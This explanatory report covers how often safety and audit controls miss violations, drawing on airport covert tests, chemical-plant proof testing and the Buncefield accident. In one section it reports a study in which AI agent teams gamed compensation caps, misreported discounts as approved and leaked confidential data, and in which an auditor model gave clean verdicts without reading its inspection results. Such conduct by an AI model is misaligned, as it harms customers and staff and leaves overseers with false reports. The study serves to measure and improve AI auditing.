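The best-known results come from the United States, where the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for airport screening. In June 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests run by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department. One tester set off a metal detector, and the officer who then patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

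The figure came from officials briefed on the results, and the government has never published it. If it is right and the tests were independent, the failure rate was between 88% and 99%. The inspector general, John Roth, later confirmed the general picture but no numbers. In *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (Roth, 2015), he called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across eight airports, though Fishel and colleagues had written of "dozens". He blamed the technology, the procedures and human error.

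In 2013 the head of the TSA described his agency's own covert testers as "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. That objection doesn't apply to the 2015 tests, because Roth used auditors without special knowledge or training. A statement in the TSA's defence, quoted in Techdirt's *TSA*, instead said that the tests covered "only a discrete segment" of the agency's capabilities. Roth had already answered such arguments by saying that he had tested the checkpoint as a whole, and that it would be misleading to deny that the results reflected aviation security overall. He probably went too far on the last point, because police, intelligence services or bomb-sniffing dogs might still catch an attacker. But the tests did measure how often a forbidden object got through the checkpoint, which exists to stop such objects.

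The 4% detection rate at US checkpoints and the 88% hit rate at a European airport measure different things. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* blurs the difference by citing the covert US tests for a 95% miss rate among baggage screeners searching for rare targets. The fake bomb on the tester's back never appeared in an X-ray image of a bag, so the paper is a poor guide to how often screeners overlook a weapon on the screen.

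Covert tests can also expose faults in the organisation around a control. In *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), the inspector general's office told Congress that tests of checked baggage in 2014 showed that the TSA had no process for finding out why its equipment failed a test. The TSA also could not independently determine whether its explosive detectors were working to the required standard. It had spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training since 2009 without improving the screening.

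The public knows much less about the later results. The inspector general's office found vulnerabilities in all four covert tests it ran between 2014 and mid-2019. *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* (Smith, 2017) reported that members of Congress called the findings of the 2017 test "disturbing". ABC News, citing an unnamed source, put the 2017 failure rate at roughly 80%. In 2019, staff of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, observed 26 of the TSA's own covert tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* concluded that the agency had become better at running tests, but that its new process for addressing the weaknesses those tests exposed had not fully worked. By September 2018, the TSA had not formally resolved any of the nine vulnerabilities that covert tests had identified since 2015.

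In the most recent known case, the inspector general issued a classified report on new covert tests on 1 November 2025. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes "serious vulnerabilities" and a key finding that the department restricted to 13 people, none of them in the leadership of the TSA, which runs the screening. Nearly five months later, the TSA had not submitted its required response. The government has published no failure rates for any of the later tests, so outsiders can judge whether screening has improved only from the unofficial figures for 2015 and 2017.

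### Rare targets are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task, in which the share of images containing a target ranged from half down to one in a hundred. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets at the highest frequency and 30% at the lowest. At one in a hundred, a thousand images contain only ten targets, so measuring one person's miss rate with any precision takes a very long session.

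*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also raise fewer false alarms. In the terms used for checks, α rises and the false-reject rate β falls, even though the person and the difficulty of the images stay the same.

Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe and colleagues found it in newly trained airport screeners in 2013. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) showed that it also occurs in a real workplace. They added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an urban hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans in a single session, where half of them showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share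 of the cancers in everyday work than in that session.

Planting violations makes them more common, so it can change the performance it is supposed to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with 102 students who searched for a T among 11 or 12 L-like shapes. In the ordinary condition, 25 of 250 displays contained a T. For about half the students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it had been. This raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. With the extra displays, students found more of the 25 ordinary targets, and false alarms stayed rare.

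In a second experiment, students searched for two different letters, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Eye tracking suggested that the planted letters drew the students' attention towards similar shapes, without making them inspect more of the display. A screener who regularly sees fictional handguns may therefore become better at finding handguns but no better at finding an unfamiliar type of bomb. This is a reason to vary the planted threats, but it is not an estimate of the effect at airports, because the students' task was much simpler than reading an X-ray image. The benefit has not been consistent in other settings either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting catch trials does not improve sensitivity over double screening.

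Whether this is a problem depends on how long the planting lasts. An airport that inserts threats every day measures its screeners under their normal working conditions, and may also improve their performance. An organisation that plants 50 false invoices in one week and then stops has measured how well its reviewers work when violations are common. Their miss rate in an ordinary week could be several times higher. A fixed program that judges each invoice separately doesn't have this problem, because earlier invoices don't affect its answer.

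Planting violations at a low rate, as Evans and colleagues did, avoids most of the distortion but takes time. At one planted record per thousand, an organisation must check 60,000 records to get 60 trials.

People may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Screeners with a poor hit rate have to retrain, so they have a reason to learn what the fictional images look like. A reviewer who notices that all the planted invoices come from suppliers with no earlier payments will catch every one and still miss a false invoice from a regular supplier. A program or language model can also behave differently if a planted record contains a test label or an unusual file name.

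### How many planted violations are enough

Suppose a control misses a share m of violations of a certain kind. The chance that it catches all of n planted ones, if the trials are independent, is (1 − m)ⁿ. With m = 5% and n = 60, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. An organisation that plants 60 violations and sees no misses can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 5%. In general, the limit is the value of m at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

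(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the 3/n rule that gave the limits for the GDPR monitor and the Nimrod fleet. With no misses, 20 trials give a limit of about 15%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. One miss in 60 trials raises the limit from 5% to nearly 8%, and the organisation would need 93 trials in total, with no further misses, to return to 5%.

The trials have to be independent. Showing the same fictional gun to one screener 60 times is closer to a single trial than to 60, and repeating a test adds nothing if the program always gives the same answer to the same record. The limit holds only for the kinds of violation in the sample, in the proportions used. If 30 of the 60 were guns and 30 were knives, the limit for either kind alone is 10%, and there is no limit at all for explosives. More trials with the same kinds of violation don't extend the limit to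 new kinds. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that gates that had rejected all 209 familiar defects accepted 14 of 60 new ones. A handful of handmade bad examples also can't test many rules, since each of Hill's could reveal at most one deleted refusal.

Planted violations measure only α, so an organisation also has to count how many sound cases the control rejects.

### Audits of AI agent teams

An organisation can test an auditor in the same way, by giving it records in which the organisation already knows what went wrong. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, did this with teams of AI agents in five simulated workplaces. They built workplaces where misconduct could easily happen, let the agents work, and established afterwards whether it had, instead of writing misconduct into the records themselves. The violations are therefore more lifelike than a picture pasted into an X-ray image,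 but the researchers had less control over which violations occurred.

One workplace tests whether agents game performance targets. Five customer-service roles can each pay compensation up to their own limit, but the company caps the total at $40 per customer per quarter. In one run, four roles each stayed within their own limit but together paid one customer $54.99. The total exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. Under stronger pressure to meet their targets, the agents paid out more and checked the payment history less often. In the other workplaces, agents could blame an outside supplier on a senior manager's word, report a discount as approved when it wasn't, pass on confidential data, or send a contract to a reviewer without the necessary documents.

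An auditor agent then read 100 records of such runs. The failure that the workplace was built to test had occurred in 44 of them. The researchers removed labels and experimental identifiers from the records, so the auditor could not use them to recognise the bad cases. It had to name the rule the agents had broken and cite the steps that proved it. A program checked that each cited step existed and contained the quoted words. Four models did this job, and one of them also did it with a short prompt that let it answer in free text.

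| Auditor | Known failures flagged (of 44) | Other records flagged (of 56) | Findings whose citations checked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 33 | 80 of 81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 28 | 83 of 85 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 22 | 70 of 73 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 18 | 10 | 21 of 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, free text | 43 | 42 | 42 of 87 |

By the 3/n rule, 44 detections without a miss support a miss rate below about 7%. But an auditor that flagged every record would also score 44 out of 44, so how often it flags records without the known failure matters as much. The results are convincing for the gaming of performance targets. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged all ten records in which the total had exceeded the cap and two of the ten in which it had not. DeepSeek flagged ten and one, and Kimi ten and none. In the contract workplace, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek each flagged all 20 records, only four of which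 contained the known failure, so their perfect detection there does not show whether they can tell records with the failure from those without it.

The findings on the 56 other records may be correct, because those records lacked the failure under test but could contain others. In one, an agent told an employee that the personnel department had confirmed a colleague's move to another team, when it had not. A second model, GPT-5 mini, reviewed 37 findings that GPT-5.6 Sol had made on these records and upheld them all. That is weaker support than a human review, since both models come from OpenAI and models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes. The auditors' false-reject rate β therefore remains unknown. Measuring it would require records that someone had searched for every kind of violation.

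Some of the detections are also less independent than they look. The payment ledger showed whether agents had exceeded the cap, but where the outcome needed judgement, GPT-5.6 Sol had decided which records counted as failures. When the same model later detected those failures as auditor, the result partly reflected its own earlier judgements.

A monitor that only searched for exact values would have missed more than half of the leaks that the judge found. In the workplace with confidential data, the researchers had filled the restricted fields with *canaries*, distinctive values that would be easy to recognise if they leaked. The judge found leaks in 70 of 90 runs, but a search for the exact values found only 32 of them, because the agents had often paraphrased.

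The researchers also repaired each workplace and ran it 20 more times. In four of the five, the failure under test did not recur. For 0 failures in 20 runs, they give an upper limit of 16.1% on the failure rate, using a slightly more cautious formula than 3/n, so the result is still compatible with a failure rate of 10%. The repaired compensation system kept every total under $40, but in some runs an agent took a request that the finance department had rejected and had it paid under another role's authority. The new check on the total could not detect this because it was a different violation.

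### Clean reports without an inspection

Grok 4.20 missed 26 of the 44 known failures, a false-accept rate of 59%. Yet 97 of its 100 reports had the required form, and 72 listed no problems. Someone who saw only the reports could have concluded that most of the agent teams were behaving well.

But according to the log of its tool use, Grok had issued commands to inspect the records, waited less than a second, and given a clean verdict before the output arrived. The verdict could not depend on what the inspection found, much like QinetiQ's signature on the unread Nimrod reports. Ma and colleagues ran each model once on each record in the same software environment, so the result may reflect how Grok handled that environment as much as its ability to audit. The effect on an organisation that used Grok in this set-up would be the same whichever explanation is right.

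The records with known violations showed that the auditor was missing violations, and the tool log helped explain why. An organisation could routinely check the log and reject any verdict submitted before the auditor received the output of its own inspection. That would prevent this shortcut, but an auditor could wait for the output and then ignore it, so the organisation would still have to include records with known violations among those it sends for audit.

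## Proof tests of industrial shutdown systems

Some chemical plants have a valve that closes only when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. A sensor measures the pressure, and a controller closes the valve to shut off the flow if the reading exceeds a limit. In a well-run plant this may not happen for years, and during that time a working valve looks the same as one that has rusted open. Engineers therefore create the alarm condition on purpose, much as airports plant violations, and check whether the system responds. They also calculate how far they can trust the system as the time since the last test increases.

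### Dangerous failures and spurious trips

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) govern these systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers those in the process industry, such as refineries and chemical plants.

A fault can make the valve close when the pressure is normal. This is a *spurious trip*, and IEC 61508 counts a failure that causes one as safe, according to Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*. It is a false reject, and everyone notices because production stops. A *dangerous failure* may instead prevent the system from acting when it should. If the system's automatic diagnostics don't reveal the failure, it is *dangerous undetected*. The probability that the system has such a failure rises until somebody finds and repairs it, as HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore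 Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains. (HSE is Britain's Health and Safety Executive.)

Whether a fault is dangerous can depend on where it occurs. A valve that fails to close is dangerous only if a safety system has to close it, according to a technical report quoted in *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary.

IEC 61511 defines a *proof test* as a "periodic test performed to detect dangerous hidden failures" (quoted in Green and Bell, 2017, *Proof Testing*). Under this definition, a repair should then, if necessary, return the system to an as-new condition or as close to it as practical.

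### Deriving λT/2

Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour, and assume that it is constant. The device works just after a test that finds every fault. The probability that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as λt is small. If the next test comes after T hours, the probability climbs in a nearly straight line from 0 to λT. A dangerous rise in pressure could come at any moment in between, so the relevant figure is the average:

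PFDavg ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

PFDavg is the *average probability of failure on demand*, where a demand is an occasion on which the system must act. With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in about 114 years, and a test every 8,760 hours (one year),

PFDavg ≈ 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044

The valve would therefore fail on about one demand in 230, a rate of 0.0044. This is a false-accept rate α averaged over time, because at any given moment the valve either works or doesn't.

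The standards sort systems into *safety integrity levels* by this figure. Level 2 requires an average between 0.001 and 0.01, and the less demanding level 1 allows up to 0.1. By the calculation so far, the valve reaches level 2.

### When the test reveals only 70% of the faults

The derivation assumed a perfect test. Let c be the test's proof-test coverage, as a share of λ. The remaining faults wait for an overhaul, which happens every T₂ hours and restores the device completely. Each group of faults has its own λT/2, and the two add up:

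PFDavg ≈ cλT₁/2 + (1 − c)λT₂/2

With 70% coverage, yearly tests and an overhaul every ten years, the first term is 0.7 × 0.0044 = 0.0031 and the second is 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ × 87,600 / 2 = 0.0131. The total is 0.0162, nearly four times the earlier figure, so the valve drops to level 1. The faults that the yearly test cannot reveal are 30% of all faults but cause 81% of the failures on demand, because they stay undetected ten times as long.

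| Yearly or monthly test | Overhaul | Faults the test can reveal | Faults it cannot reveal | PFDavg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, 100% coverage | not needed | 0.0044 | 0 | 0.0044 |
| Yearly, 70% coverage | every 10 years | 0.0031 | 0.0131 | 0.0162 |
| Monthly, 70% coverage | every 10 years | 0.0003 | 0.0131 | 0.0134 |
| Yearly, 70% coverage | every 5 years | 0.0031 | 0.0066 | 0.0096 |

Testing twelve times as often brings only a small improvement, while one extra overhaul per decade is just enough to return the valve to level 2. The risk also grows between overhauls, which the average does not show. Just before a ten-year overhaul, the probability of failure is about 0.032, twice the average.

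Coverage of 70% is realistic for a valve. Valve Magazine (2017) gives this figure as typical for a test that confirms only that the valve can move through its full range, and says coverage may be much lower if the valve must also shut tightly.

Tests miss faults in the parts they leave out. HSE's guidance mentions canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, which a test would destroy, and parts that workers could test only by exposing themselves to toxic or flammable materials. Green and Bell add the small pipes connecting a sensor to the process, which some tests ignore. If such a pipe is blocked, the sensor can pass a test at its own terminals but fail to register the pressure in the plant.

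### Moving a valve without closing it

Fully closing a valve usually stops production, so many plants use a *partial stroke test*, which moves the valve by 10% to 20% of its range and back. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* works through a case with invented failure rates. The valve in the example closes when a solenoid (an electrically operated switch) releases the air that holds it open.

| Fault | Rate per year | Does a partial stroke reveal it? |
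|---|---|---|
| The solenoid does not release the air | 0.005 | yes |
| The valve sticks open | 0.004 | yes |
| The valve does not close fully, or leaks when closed | 0.001 | no |
| Other, unknown faults | 0.006 | no |

The valve can be fully tested only when the plant shuts down, every four years. Without partial tests, the average probability of failure is 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032. A partial stroke every three months lowers it to 0.015. Even hourly partial strokes could not lower it below 0.014, because only the full test can detect the last two faults.

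The largest entry is for unknown faults, so someone had to estimate a rate for faults that nobody had identified. Test records are a better basis. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer, 2010) estimates coverage for oxygen sensors that get a partial test after three, six and nine months and a full test after twelve. In its example, the partial tests found 16 failures and the full tests found 35. If the partial tests could reveal every fault, they should have found about three quarters of the 51 failures, or 38, so their estimated coverage is 16/38, or 42%.

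An organisation can make the same comparison wherever it runs a quick check often and a thorough one occasionally. If the thorough check keeps finding more faults than its frequency would suggest, the quick one is missing a whole class of faults. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 51 failures, and it assumes that the full test is complete.

### The overfill switch at Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. A gauge measured the level and was supposed to set off three alarms as the tank filled. If the level kept rising, a separate switch near the top was meant to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, so the reading stayed below all three alarm levels. The switch also failed to respond, and by 05:37 petrol was running out of the roof vents.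 More than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded shortly after six. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days.

The COMAH Competent Authority, made up of HSE and the Environment Agency, regulates major accident hazards. Its official account, *Buncefield*, describes a switch that staff tested periodically and that the test itself could disable.

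The switch had a lever with three positions, and in normal use it was horizontal. To test the switch, someone raised the lever, which set off the alarm circuit as a full tank should. The lowered position was meant for tanks where the same switch detects a low level. On a tank that needed protection against overfilling, it only disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the installers seem to have thought it was to prevent tampering, and left it off. Without the padlock, the lever stayed in the disabled position after a test or could fall into it.

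The test could fail, since a broken alarm circuit would have produced no alarm, but it did not cover this fault. Going by the regulator's description, raising the lever would have set off the alarm wherever the lever had been since the previous test, so a tester could have raised it from the disabled position, heard the alarm and recorded a pass. The lever also bypassed the floating lid inside the tank, so a pass could not show that rising petrol would operate the switch.

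The proof test met the first part of the IEC definition, at least for the alarm circuit, but not the second, because it didn't leave the system in working order. Green and Bell advise recording a device's condition both as found and as left. At Buncefield, that would have helped only if the staff had known which lever position was right. After the accident, the manufacturer fitted a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal, which is more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing the right position.

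The switch was also more important than its designers intended, because the gauge kept sticking. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and each time the switch was the only automatic protection left. Staff often freed the gauge by raising it and letting it settle, and didn't always log the fault. A red emergency stop button on the control-room screen was meant to close the tank's valves, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors did not know this, and the maintenance contractor had never tested the button.

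Independent auditors had examined the Buncefield site. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the audits checked whether systems were in place, but not whether staff used them or whether they worked. Haddon-Cave found much the same with the Nimrod. Courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

### What a test costs

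In an example from Green and Bell, one test of a shutdown system costs about £137,550, of which £136,000 is lost production and £500 pays for the two people who carry out the test. This gives a plant manager a strong reason to test less often. For a system with a failure rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, testing every two years instead of every year doubles the average probability that the system fails when needed, from 0.007 to 0.014, and lowers its safety integrity level from 2 to 1.

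Some tests are also dangerous. Testing every part of a fire or gas detector requires real conditions, and Brissaud and colleagues point out that starting a fire or releasing toxic gas may cause more harm than the test prevents.

A test can also introduce a fault, and testing more often doesn't reduce this risk. Suppose one test in a hundred leaves the valve disabled and the next test always reveals it. The valve is then out of action for 1% of the intervals between tests, which adds 0.01 to the average however long the interval is. With yearly tests, the total rises from 0.0044 to about 0.014. Monthly tests would reduce the 0.0044 to 0.0004 but leave the 0.01 unchanged. If the next test doesn't reveal the fault, as probably happened at Buncefield, disabled devices accumulate and the average is higher still.

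### Whether the formula fits a software control

The standards use this calculation for random hardware failures. They address design mistakes, including those in software, through requirements on how engineers develop the system. λT/2 would apply to an organisation's nightly payment program only if several assumptions held.

For the formula to apply to software, new hidden faults would have to appear at a constant rate. Metal corrodes a little every day, but software does not wear out like this, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. In an unchanged deterministic program, a fault responds to the same inputs every time. According to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015), failures in use still occur at a steady average rate if each error rarely causes a failure and different errors are independent. But that is the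 rate at which existing faults cause failures, and the formula needs the rate at which new hidden faults appear. For software, this depends on updates, new data formats and moved folders. Tests should therefore be run after each change, and also on a schedule because other people's changes may go unannounced.

Backups would have to fail independently. In the oxygen sensor example, the system works as long as any two of its six sensors do, and if it is only given full tests once a year, it fails on about 1% of demands. A single sensor with the same failure rate would be out of action about 23% of the time. Adding the other five sensors gives this improvement only if the sensors' faults are unrelated. Six copies of one program share every design fault, so they protect against such faults no better than a single copy.

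The coverage figure would have to give more weight to common faults, but a mutation score counts each deliberate change once, so it cannot simply replace c. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. A test could reveal all of those faults and still miss the few that cause most failures.

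The formula would hold only if demands were rare and unrelated to the faults. HSE's rule is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1, so that a test usually finds a fault before a real demand occurs. With one unapproved payment a month and a yearly test, the product is 12. The formula also assumes that demands come at random times, but an employee who knows that the program has stopped working can make the payment then.

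Engineers can also estimate software's probability of failure on demand by running many realistic demands through it. The tests must occur with the same probabilities as in real operation, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Zhao adds that the simplest calculation also needs independent demands, an unchanged configuration and an accurate way to recognise failures. The target for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England was a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) puts the number of tests needed for such a target at between 10,000 and 100,000. The 3/n rule gives 30,000 tests without a failure. A change to the program can invalidate the result.

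The payment program's owner can use the test interval without knowing λ. If a planted payment shows in March that the program works and another shows in June that it doesn't, the empty lists since March are no longer evidence of compliance, and someone has to recheck the payments made between the two trials. Monthly trials would limit the recheck to a month of payments and cost far less than stopping a chemical plant. The program's folder setting is the equivalent of the lever at Buncefield. If a tester points the program at a folder of planted payments and forgets to point it back, every later trial will pass while the real payments go unexamined. The trial should therefore run through the live folder, and the tester should confirm afterwards that the program is still counting real payments.
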